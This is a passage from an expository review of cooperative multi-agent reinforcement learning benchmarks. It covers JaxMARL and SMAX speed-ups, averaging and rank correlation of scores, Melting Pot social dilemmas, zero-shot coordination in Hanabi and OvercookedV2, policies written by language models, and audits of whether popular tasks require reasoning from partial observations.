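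Training speeds up less than simulation alone, because the networks also take time to compute. A single PPO run in JaxMARL was up to 14 times faster on MPE than in existing libraries, and up to 31 times faster on SMAX, its imitation of SMAC, than on SMAC itself. The speed-up is much larger when a researcher trains many teams in parallel on one GPU. JaxMARL completed 1,024 QMIX runs on Spread in 198 seconds, while PyMARL took 70 minutes for one, so each run was about 21,500 times faster. For IPPO, each run was 12,500 times faster. Parallel training doesn't help someone who wants a single run, but it suits the repeated runs and hyperparameter searches that the stricter protocols require.

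Off-policy methods benefit less because their store of old episodes fills the graphics card's memory, leaving room for fewer copies of the game. An average run on SMAX took 60 minutes for Q-learning methods and 10 for PPO. Because of memory limits, Rutherford and colleagues also left Hanabi and the two largest SMAX scenarios out of their comparison of the two families of methods.

SMAX isn't an exact copy of SMAC either. It has eight of the old maps and three scenarios in the style of SMACv2, but no Medivacs, Colossi or Banelings. It therefore lacks `MMM2` and `2c_vs_64zg`, two of the three maps behind QMIX's lead over VDN in 2019. Some maps, such as `10m_vs_11m`, are much harder than in SMAC, and others, such as `3s_vs_5z`, are much easier. One improvement is that SMAX's scripted enemies use only what their own units can see. When the armies are equal, a team that copied the script would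 win about half the time, so a win rate well below 50% shows that a method failed to learn. This is hard to establish on SMACv2.

For methods with centralised training, Rutherford and colleagues recommend at least all the SMAX scenarios, Hanabi with two to five players, and Overcooked. For cooperative tasks with continuous actions, they recommend MABrax, their version of Multi-Agent MuJoCo. They describe these sets as minimal and encourage wider testing. Researchers also often use Hanabi and Overcooked to test how agents cope with new partners.

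Fast simulation removes much of the objection that testing on many tasks takes too much compute, but only for environments that someone has rewritten to run fast. *Multi-Agent Craftax*, also written in JAX, reports 250 million steps of IPPO training in under an hour on one GPU. But JaxMARL's suite doesn't include the football game, and faster simulation doesn't speed up the learning algorithm itself. On Papadopoulos and colleagues' warehouse tasks, training took an average of nine hours with MAA2C and 19 days with EMC.

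### The objection that averages hide too much

Even if a researcher can run the wide set of tasks, averaging the scores can mislead readers about which method won, as two of Papadopoulos and colleagues' methods show. The table shows each score divided by the best score on the same task, as in Rutherford and colleagues' work, so the best method on each task gets 1.

| | QMIX | MAA2C |
|---|---|---|
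| Cooperative Pong | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Foraging, 7 agents | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| **Average of these two** | **0.54** | **0.50** |
| Foraging, 8 agents | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| **Average of all three** | **0.37** | **0.67** |

On the first two tasks, each method is excellent at one and useless at the other, so their averages are similar and middling. Adding one more foraging task puts MAA2C's average far ahead, although neither method has changed.

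Rutherford and colleagues average within each environment first and then across environments, so an environment no longer counts for more because it has more scenarios. This gives QMIX 0.53 and MAA2C 0.50, which are still middling. These averages also depend on what counts as one environment, and it isn't obvious whether SMAX and SMACv2, for example, are one or two.

Advocates of a wide set of tasks can publish the profile of scores instead of a single ranking. They also have a statistical reason to do so. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, finds that when no algorithm dominates across all environments, identifying the best one on average can take hundreds or thousands of runs. It advises against relying on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 runs per task. If the methods have different strengths, a single ranking takes a great deal of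 computing to establish and has little practical value.

A profile still doesn't show how a team got its score. In Craftax's cooperative version, agents trained with MAPPO traded more than agents trained with the other methods, and their warriors made stone swords more often, yet they earned the lowest return. *Coordination Matters* (2026) likewise finds that policies with nearly the same result can differ in how they coordinate. Its testbed changes one thing at a time (the size of the area, the number of jobs or the number of agents), so a difference in scores has one possible cause. This kind of variety keeps much of what defenders of small, fixed tasks value.

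### How to measure whether rankings transfer

Both large comparisons show that rankings sometimes fail to transfer, but neither measures how often. A standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ methods ranked on two tasks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings agree, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For the nine methods in Papoudakis and colleagues' table, it comes to:

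| | `MMM2` | Foraging | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predator-prey** | 0.80 | 0.21 | −0.28 |
| **`MMM2`** | | 0.21 | −0.08 |
| **Foraging** | | | 0.73 |

The methods rank similarly on predator-prey and `MMM2`, and their rankings on foraging and the warehouse are also similar to each other. The rankings from the first pair agree little or not at all with those from the second. Judging by these figures, testing on both SMAC and MPE gives much of the same information twice, and adding a task with rare rewards would give more new information than adding another battle.

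The comparison covers only four tasks, with five runs per method, and the unequal training lengths may have caused part of the split. Even within SMAC, the correlation between `MMM2` and `corridor` in the same study is only 0.47. A low correlation between two environments is weak evidence that they differ unless the correlations within each are clearly higher.

A convincing study would run the same methods on every environment, with the same training budget and an equal search for settings on each. It would split the runs on each task into halves and check how well the results from one half predict those from the other, since results from another task can't be expected to predict them any better. Then it would test whether the ranking of methods on SMAC predicts their ranking on an environment left out of the analysis. If SMAC results predict the warehouse results about as well as results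 on half of the SMAC maps predict those on the other half, a few shared tasks are enough. Otherwise, there is a strong case for testing on many more tasks.

In single-agent research, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* tuned its algorithms separately on 114 datasets. No algorithm dominated, and subsets with as many datasets as the established suites gave conflicting rankings. The study took nearly a million GPU-hours, but a multi-agent version on fast environments would take far less. Testing nine methods on 20 tasks, with 50 trial settings and ten final runs for each method on each task, would take 10,800 runs, or between 1,800 and 10,800 GPU-hours at JaxMARL's training times for SMAX.

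Such a study could also identify a handful of cooperative tasks that best represent the rest. *ARLBench* (2024) does this for single-agent environments, picking small groups whose ranking of hyperparameter settings correlates well with the ranking on the full collection. Choosing tasks by appearance is unreliable, as the two Hoppers show. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* measured what tasks demand and found that SMAX's newer scenarios require coordination over time but not at the same moment, while the original Overcooked requires the reverse.

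A study of shared-reward tasks would not show whether algorithm rankings hold when the rewards change. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) kept the environments fixed and varied how much agents benefit from one another's success. Independent learners led on some environments under one reward rule, methods with centralised training led when each agent kept its own reward, and the ranking changed again when agents shared all rewards.

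## The case for testing conflicting interests and unfamiliar partners

Almost every task described so far gives a team one reward and lets its members train together for millions of steps. Some researchers think this setup leaves out most of the cooperation that matters. Drivers, traders and colleagues usually want partly different things and often deal with people they have never met.

### What these researchers want to measure

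In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) sort situations by how far the parties' interests agree, from pure common interest to pure conflict, with mixed motives filling the broad middle. They illustrate its breadth with games in which two players have two choices each. Ranking the outcomes for each player gives 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is rarer still with a third player, because two players can usually gain by cooperating against the third. This count doesn't show how often people meet each kind of game, though, and they offer their claim about the real world only as a belief.

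They expect much research to keep using shared rewards, but they also want work on mixed motives, because trust, deception and commitment become problems only when interests differ. Suppose a car wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A second car would make room if the first were certain to move on, but not if it might stay in the gap. The first car therefore benefits if it can make a promise that the second believes. If both had the same reward, the second would have no reason to doubt the first.

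*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) adds the problem of unfamiliar partners. A company that makes self-driving cars doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, but either way they will meet human drivers and rival companies' cars. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* addresses both conflicting interests and unfamiliar partners by defining cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to reach its goals in ways that also help others, across many environments and partners.

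Conflicting interests and unfamiliar partners are separate demands, and a test can include either one without the other.

| | Partners trained together | Partners are strangers |
|---|---|---|
| **Same reward** | SMAC, most uses of Spread | Hanabi and Overcooked, when separately trained agents meet |
| **Different rewards** | Tag in MPE, Clean Up during training | Melting Pot's test scenarios, the Concordia contest |

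Samvelyan and colleagues limited SMAC to agents with shared interests and familiar partners, partly because scores depend on the choice of opponents when interests conflict. Any test with conflicting interests or unfamiliar partners has to address this problem.

### Clean Up, a social dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma with a single choice. In a sequential social dilemma, players face the same temptation to defect over many steps, so agents have to learn cooperation as a pattern of behavior while also learning to move around and find food.

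Clean Up is a sequential social dilemma for seven players. A player earns 1 point for each apple it collects in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a nearby river at a constant rate, which slows apple growth and, above a certain level, stops it. Players can remove pollution only from close by, so a player that cleans has to leave the orchard and earns nothing meanwhile. Players can also zap one another, which removes the victim from the game for 50 steps.

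According to Leibo and colleagues, one cleaner can't keep the apples growing fast, and two is usually the most efficient number. The figures below are invented to follow that pattern, with the players in the orchard sharing the apples equally.

| Cleaners | Apples collected | Each player in the orchard | Each cleaner | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 3.3 | 0 | 2.9 |
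| 2 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 90 | 22.5 | 0 | 12.9 |

If one of two cleaners goes back to the orchard, its own reward rises from 0 to 3.3, but the group loses 80 apples. The players could take turns at the river and earn 14.3 each, but a player that takes its turn has to rely on the others to take theirs. A shared reward would remove the problem, because every player would receive the average in the last column and neither cleaner would gain by leaving.

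Commons Harvest tests restraint. An eaten apple regrows with a probability of 2.5% per step if at least three other apples are nearby, 0.5% if there are two, 0.1% if there is one, and never if there are none. A player alone would leave the last apples in a patch. When others are present, each player has a reason to take those apples before someone else does, and once they are gone, the patch never regrows.

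### How Melting Pot works

Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, contains both games. Leibo and colleagues built it around the idea that one agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment, so changing the other players creates a new test. This takes much less work than designing a new test world, which takes about as much work as designing a video game.

1. Researchers choose a *substrate*, which is the world without its players: the map, the objects, the rules and the reward that each player receives. The 2021 release has 21 substrates for 2 to 16 players.
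2. They train a population of agents on the substrate, with any method and for as long as they like.
3. Melting Pot supplies a *background population* of agents that the trained agents have never met.
4. A *scenario* combines the substrate with a mixture of the two groups. The agents under test are called *focal* agents.
5. Everyone plays without further learning, and the score is the average return of the focal agents.

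For a scenario with $N$ players, let $c_i$ be 1 if player $i$ is focal and 0 if it belongs to the background, and let $m$ be the number of focal players. The score is

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \, \mathbb{E}[R_i],$$

where $R_i$ is player $i$'s return. If four focal players earn 30, 20, 10 and 0 apples while three background players earn 40 each, the score is 15. Leibo and colleagues then rescale the scores on each scenario so that the worst agent they tested gets 0 and the best gets 1.

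The focal players are drawn at random from the trained population, so a team can't rely on a fixed division of labour in which one agent always cleans. Focal agents are the majority in *resident* scenarios and the minority in *visitor* scenarios. In a *universalisation* test, copies of a single agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

The designers trained the background agents by rewarding them for particular events, such as cleaning the river. For more complex behaviour, they linked several trained skills with short hand-written rules. One agent made this way cleans only while others are cleaning. Clean Up has seven scenarios of this kind and a universalisation test.

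| Background agents | Number | Focal agents | What works for the focal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and rarely eat | 4 | 3 | Eat apples |
| Only eat | 3 | 4 | Keep the river clean without help |
| Switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps, cleaning first | 4 | 3 | Eat while the others clean, and clean while they eat |
| The same, eating first | 4 | 3 | The same, without retaliating at the start |
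| Cleans if at least one other player does | 1 | 6 | Always have someone at the river |
| Clean if at least two others do | 2 | 5 | Send two cleaners, then withdraw one |
| Cleans if at least two others do | 1 | 6 | Keep two cleaners there, though this makes three in all |
| None (copies of one agent) | 0 | 7 | Neither free-ride nor clean all the time |

An agent that responds to any selfish act by being selfish forever would do badly in the fourth row, because it would treat the first 250 steps as a betrayal even though its partners were about to start cleaning.

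*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the paper on the enlarged suite, compares this mixing of populations to people from many cultures immigrating to one place. The suite takes its name from this comparison.

### Agents trained to share did worse among strangers

Leibo and colleagues trained three algorithms on every substrate for a billion steps per agent. They also trained a "prosocial" version of each, in which the players shared their rewards. This turns a mixed-motive task into a shared-reward task during training, so comparing the versions shows how much performance the usual shared-reward approach loses when the partners change.

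Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones. In two games about coordination, prosocial versions of two of the algorithms did about as well as the selfish versions in training but much worse in the test scenarios, where their scores were closer to those of a random agent. They had trained only with cooperative partners, so selfish ones could exploit them. The exception was Clean Up, which only prosocial agents learned to play significantly better than at random, presumably because selfish learners never discovered that cleaning leads to reward. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents will have to balance selfishness and generosity according to the situation.

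These results come from one training run per algorithm and substrate, with settings taken from the original publications and no tuning. Given how much tuning changed results on SMAC, the ranking of the three algorithms is weak evidence of which is best. The gap between training scores and test scores is more convincing because it recurs across several games.

### A hard-coded winner

The suite has since grown to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. The Cooperative AI Foundation chose it for a contest in 2023 because it combines mixed motives, large populations and tests of generalisation. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues) reports the results, and *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analyses the data further.

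Twenty-three teams took part, and the organisers tested the final entries on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. The winner used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular substrates, or game worlds. Melting Pot hides only the partners, so the teams knew the worlds in advance and could write rules for them.

Tešić and colleagues labelled each scenario with the social abilities it requires, then used a statistical model to infer each entry's abilities from the scenarios in which it did well. The top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that required none of these abilities, and some lower-ranked entries showed stronger cooperative abilities. The analysis depends on labels that Tešić and colleagues want to refine, but together with the hard-coded winner it is good evidence that the overall score partly rewarded something other than cooperation.

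Some researchers use Melting Pot's games without its tests with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) left out these tests in the four games it used and replaced the individual rewards with their sum, so its results belong with those from other shared-reward benchmarks.

### Partners who share a goal but not a history

Strangers can fail to cooperate even when they want exactly the same thing. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players who can't talk each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they both get the points it is worth, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

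Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 point every time. Their choice is an arbitrary convention, and another pair would probably settle on a different lever, so agents from different pairs would usually earn nothing together. An agent paired with a stranger should pull the tenth lever, which stands out and earns 0.9 if both pull it. The other nine look alike, so two strangers who choose among them match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average.

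Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents to work well with partners they have never trained with. In Hu, Lerer and colleagues' version, the partners come from independent designers who also prepared their agents for unfamiliar partners, and nobody can adjust a policy once play begins. Ad hoc teamwork is a broader problem in which an agent joins teammates of any kind and usually learns about them during play. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed an ad hoc teamwork test in which an agent studies ten recorded games by its new teammates before playing one game with them.

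Other-Play, Hu, Lerer and colleagues' method, changes the training objective. Ordinary self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest return $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies. Other-Play looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi} \, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged and $\phi$ is one of them, picked at random. In the lever game, $\phi$ shuffles the nine equal levers. An agreement on "the third lever" then fails most of the time during training, while the tenth lever keeps working.

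### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They score up to 25 points by laying cards in order in five colours, and may give only a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Experienced groups develop conventions that let them use hints to signal what to do as well. Agents that train together also invent conventions. In one pair, the first agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card".

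Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods: SAD, a strong learning method for Hanabi; SAD with Other-Play; SAD with a side task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable; and SAD with both. For Other-Play, $\Phi$ contained every way of swapping the colours. Cross-play is the average score of pairs whose members trained separately.

| Method | With the partner from training | Cross-play |
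|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the side task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The methods score nearly the same in the first column, so a benchmark that tested only co-trained teams would have ranked them as equals. The side task, designed for Hanabi, helped more than Other-Play did on its own.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with an ordinary self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of the 20 comparisons on the same deck and lower in three. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained copies of itself, so a high cross-play score doesn't guarantee that an agent can play well with people.

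Other-Play also has a gap in its theory. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that several incompatible policies can be equally good by its objective, and that it doesn't consistently choose between them. One of the Hanabi agents suggests how this can happen. It used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works when the colours are swapped but that a stranger wouldn't guess. Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule and prove that the result is optimal for the problem as Hu, Lerer and colleagues described it. But an arbitrary tie-breaking rule is itself a convention, so they conclude that the problem needs a new definition.

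### Overcooked and its second version

Many studies of how agents cooperate with people use Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the agents' failures with unfamiliar partners have little to do with coordination. For example, if a person puts plates on several counters, a trained agent may stand still in a corner because it has never seen a kitchen in that state.

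To test this, they trained ten agents per kitchen layout, each playing only with itself, but let training episodes start from situations that had come up when different agents played together. The table gives the scores for the three layouts where agents that had not trained together had done badly.

| Layout | Ordinary training: own partner / strangers | Varied starts: own partner / strangers |
|---|---|---|
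| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The evidence is strong for Forced Coordination, where the gap nearly vanished. On the other two layouts, scores with unfamiliar partners more than doubled, but gaps of 71 and 44 points remained, so unfamiliar situations may be only part of the explanation.

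Their replacement, OvercookedV2, limits how far the cooks can see and shows the current recipe to only one of them. It deducts points for a wrong dish. The new layouts come in three kinds:

- In *grounded coordination*, the informed cook can pay to press a button that reveals the recipe.
- In *test-time protocol formation*, there is no such button, but both cooks learn when a delivery was right, so they can work out a code as they play.
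- In *demo cook*, the informed cook can only show the recipe by putting the right ingredient into a pot.

Self-play agents scored between 145 and 195 with the partners they trained with and between −81 and 40 with unfamiliar ones. Varied starts helped much less than before. Other-Play, which had done very well in Hanabi, scored between −11 and 4 with unfamiliar partners on the first two kinds of layout. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the field needed fundamentally new methods that adapt during play.

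### Policies written by language models

Twenty months later, general-purpose language models reached high scores on all these layouts by writing programs to play the game. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model a description of the game and two hours to write its program. The model could run its program against itself and revise it, but it had no access to the internet, the game's source code or other runs. The finished program then played without further help from the model. Chirra and colleagues ran each model six times independently, wording the instructions differently each time, and paired the resulting programs.

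The table compares scores with unfamiliar partners. The middle column gives the best result among the four methods Gessler and colleagues tested, and the last column gives the result for Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model.

| Layout | Best earlier method | Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | 46 | 134 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | 6 | 130 |
| Test-time protocol, simple | 6 | 172 |
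| Test-time protocol, wide | 23 | 218 |
| Demo cook, simple | 112 | 196 |
| Demo cook, wide | 62 | 203 |

Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together, and those by the most capable models made the best partners. But when Chirra and colleagues instead asked for programs that scored as well as possible with their own partners, stronger models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with those partners and with strangers. Greater ability alone therefore didn't keep programs from relying on private conventions.

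The models may have known the game from their training data, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts, and its programs still beat every earlier method on all of them. The models also did well on two layouts that Chirra and colleagues had just invented. A more serious objection is that the models may not be strangers to one another, since they have learned from much of the same text. Chirra and colleagues reply that people also rely on a shared understanding when they cooperate with someone new.

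The Hanabi tests included two more kinds of partner: a pair of bots trained on records of human games, and the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows a published set of human conventions. Some of the language models received a written description of these conventions. The "hybrid" in the last row is a neural network that trained by self-play while imitating a program written by GPT-6 Astra. Off-belief learning is an earlier method that restricts how agents may interpret one another's past moves.

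| Method | Own partner | Separately trained copies | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| IPPO with a strong bonus for random play | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no description | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with description | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
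| Hybrid | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The second row shows that agents can do well in cross-play and still do badly with other partners. The bonus for random play almost completely closed the gap between separately trained copies, but the agents got worse with the bots trained on human games and scored only 4.4 with the Will-Hanabi bot. The programs are weaker players with their own partners but far better at following conventions that a person can write down. None of these tests used live human partners.

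### Language-model agents with mixed motives

All the agents in Hanabi and Overcooked share a goal. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that added conflicting interests. The contest ran in Concordia, a text-based simulator in which one language model acts as game master and describes what happens.

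In three of the five tasks, merchants haggle over fruit, friends who prefer different pubs want to go together, and two villages need an alliance against raiders. In another, workers decide whether to strike. If enough of them strike, the boss raises everyone's wages, but those who stay at work keep earning in the meantime.

The contest adopted much of Melting Pot's design, including substrates, background populations, resident and visitor scenarios, and partners hidden until the test. For scoring, however, Melting Pot counts the focal agents' rewards, while the Concordia protocol counts the share of players who act cooperatively, as the designers define cooperation for each task. Entrants wrote code around a fixed language model, for example to manage its memory or do calculations, instead of training agents by trial and error.

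Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Their average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 is the highest, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" baseline. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or enforcing norms lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points each. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks measure those abilities, but scores would also drop if those scenarios were harder for some other reason.

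The scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Every entry had to use Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, a small model that sometimes failed to produce meaningful output. Several entrants also reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the hidden ones, which suggests overfitting. Stronger models scored much higher in OvercookedV2, so a repeat of the contest with them might turn out very differently.

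### Choosing the partners

The choice of partners matters as much as Samvelyan and colleagues feared. In the Hanabi table, agents trained with off-belief learning score very well with copies of themselves, well with bots trained on human games and very poorly with the Will-Hanabi bot. A paper that reported only one of these columns would mislead readers.

Supporters of such tests can reply that shared-reward benchmarks also depend on a choice of partners and opponents, which the designers fixed for every user. SMAC's enemy follows one script, and Kim and colleagues' results on SMAX show how much changing the script can matter. Testing a team only with the partners it trained with is also a choice, and the one most favourable to the team. If everyone uses the same published set of partners, as in Melting Pot, scores are as comparable as they are on SMAC.

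That makes a score repeatable, but Chirra and colleagues point out that a varied set of artificial partners may not resemble the people or machines an agent will meet. An agent that scores well with people may still not satisfy them. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) had people play Hanabi with AI agents and found that the team's final score only weakly predicted how much they liked the agent. The agent's self-play and cross-play scores predicted people's preferences weakly to moderately. Tests with live partners are slow and expensive, but self-play and cross-play scores can't fully replace them.

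### Reading a social score

Agents can score highly in Melting Pot by taking advantage of others, which is impossible when all agents share one reward. When focal agents in Clean Up meet a population that cleans and rarely eats, their best response is to eat the apples and leave the cleaning to the others. In a scenario based on the game of chicken, a lone visitor among peaceful players scores most by being aggressive. Both are sensible tests of whether an agent can judge a situation, but neither measures kindness or fairness.

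Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest two further measures, the average return of the background players and how equally they share it. Prosocial agents usually ranked above selfish ones on the first measure, the reverse of their order on the main score. Reporting this measure alongside the main score would show whether an agent succeeds with its partners or at their expense. Researchers would lose the single ranking that makes shared-reward benchmarks convenient, and would have to say which result matters more for the intended use.

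### Systems with a single owner

A company that runs every robot in a warehouse wants the warehouse to do well and doesn't care which robot earns the reward, so a shared reward is the right model. A test of bargaining or trust would measure skills that the robots never need. Dafoe and colleagues largely accept this. They distinguish "vertical" problems, where one party's wishes take priority, from "horizontal" problems, where several parties' wishes count, and say Cooperative AI is mainly about horizontal problems.

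Even when one company owns all the robots in a warehouse, replacing half the fleet or buying from a second supplier puts together robots that never trained with one another. The robots share a goal, so the owner doesn't need to test them on social dilemmas. But their conventions may clash as badly as those of the Hanabi agents, so tests like OvercookedV2 are relevant.

Training agents with one shared reward can be risky when they work among other people's agents. The self-driving car company could train its fleet this way, since it owns all the cars. But Leibo and colleagues' prosocial agents also learned from a shared reward, and in several games they became easy to exploit once other parties joined in.

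## Do the popular tasks require reasoning from incomplete information?

In a Dec-POMDP, an agent has to infer what it cannot see and predict teammates who act on information it lacks. Stricter rules for using SMAC and MPE may be enough if the benchmarks require this reasoning. But if a team can score highly without it, even a precisely measured score is little evidence of how well the team handles the problem a Dec-POMDP describes.

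Many researchers assume that the popular tasks require reasoning from incomplete information. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) justifies using a recurrent network by citing SMAC's "severe partial observability", although open-loop teams had won on many SMAC maps four years earlier.

### Teams that scored well without seeing anything

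*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) introduces a small task called the Prediction Game. At each step, each of four agents picks an action and guesses what the other three are picking. An agent observes only what its two neighbours did one step earlier, and the team's shared reward is the accuracy of the guesses. In principle, an agent needs a good model of the others to do well.

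If all four agents always pick action 2 and always guess that the others will too, they are right every time without needing to look. To see whether agents would find a shortcut like this, Tessera and colleagues trained ordinary IPPO teams and "blind" ones, which received no observations, not even the time step or their own past actions. The researchers then replaced two of the four trained agents with scripted ones and measured the scores again.

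| Team | All four trained together | Two replaced by scripted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Memoryless | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Memoryless, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind recurrent team scored about 90% as much as the sighted one, and the blind memoryless team about 96%. After the swap, the sighted agents did no better than the blind ones (the confidence intervals overlap), so they had not learned to use what they saw. The drop in the last column alone would not show this, since new partners are usually harder to predict.

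A scripted agent repeats one action for a fixed number of steps, then switches to the next. With four actions, it might play 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0. It starts each episode at a random point in its cycle, so its partners cannot predict its actions by prior agreement. When Tessera and colleagues trained new teams with two scripted agents present from the start, the recurrent agents learned to recognise and predict the cycles. Memoryless agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The same networks and algorithm could therefore learn to reason from past observations when the task required it.

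Tessera and colleagues conclude that if agents can coordinate easily through a convention, a shortcut that fails with other partners, the benchmark needs a second look. Researchers had mostly treated such conventions as a fault in the algorithm, to be fixed by a method such as Other-Play.

This argument needs two qualifications. First, agents in the Prediction Game choose what they have to predict, so they lose nothing by making themselves predictable, whereas a marine that does the same thing at every step will probably die. The game therefore shows that trained agents will ignore their observations when doing so doesn't reduce their reward, but not how often real benchmarks allow this. Second, some tasks can't be solved without a convention. The symbols in speaker-listener have no preset meaning, so a successful pair has to invent a code, but the listener still has to observe the symbols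 it receives, and a convention is a sign of a weak task only if it replaces observation.

### Six measurements

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, the same five researchers audited 37 scenarios to see how common the problem is. They trained recurrent and memoryless versions of IPPO and MAPPO teams, with ten runs each and settings tuned for each scenario, then examined how the trained agents behaved.

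One of their six measurements compares scores, and the other five use mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The conditional form allows for what an observer already knows:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X, Z),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose an agent is about to go left or right and an observer who knows $Z$ considers both equally likely. The uncertainty is 1 bit. If learning $X$ lets the observer guess correctly three times out of four, 0.81 bits remain, so $X$ supplied 0.19 bits. The audit reports such figures as a share of the starting uncertainty, here 19%.

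In the table, $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes now, $a_i$ is its action, and $h_i$ is its history up to the previous step. $J$ is the average return.

| Measurement | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Memory gap | Do teams with memory score higher? | $J_{\text{recurrent}} - J_{\text{memoryless}}$ |
| History–action relevance | Does an agent's past help predict its action, beyond what it sees now? | $I(h_i; a_i \mid o_i)$ |
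| Observation–action relevance | How well does what it sees now predict its action? | $I(o_i; a_i)$ |
| Private information flow | Does a teammate's knowledge help predict its action, beyond its own knowledge? | $I(h_j, o_j; a_i \mid h_i, o_i)$ |
| Action coupling | Do two agents' simultaneous actions go together, beyond what they both see? | $I(a_i; a_j \mid o_i, o_j)$ |
| Directed information | Does a teammate's past help predict its next action, beyond its own past? | $I(h_j; a_i \mid h_i)$, averaged over the episode |

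Estimates of mutual information from limited data are usually above zero even for unrelated quantities. The researchers therefore shuffled each agent's actions within every episode, which breaks any link between actions and events but preserves how often the agent chose each action. They repeated the measurement on the shuffled data and counted a result only if it exceeded the shuffled average.

A scenario passes the memory test if recurrent teams outperform memoryless ones in a paired one-sided Wilcoxon test ($p < 0.05$) and history–action relevance exceeds its shuffled baseline. It passes the tests for teammate information, simultaneous coordination and coordination over time if the matching measurement exceeds its baseline. The measurement has to exceed the baseline for only one agent in one version of the trained team.

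This makes a "no" on the last three tests more informative than a "yes". Pure noise would exceed the average for shuffled data about half the time, and most scenarios had four chances to pass, one for each trained version. Many of the values that passed are also small. If a teammate's history accounts for 5% of the uncertainty in a left-or-right choice, knowing that history raises an observer's accuracy only from 50% to 63%.

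### Results on 37 scenarios

The table gives the number of scenarios that passed each test.

| Benchmark | Memory helps | Teammate's information helps predict actions | Simultaneous coordination | Coordination over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, old SMAC maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style scenarios | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
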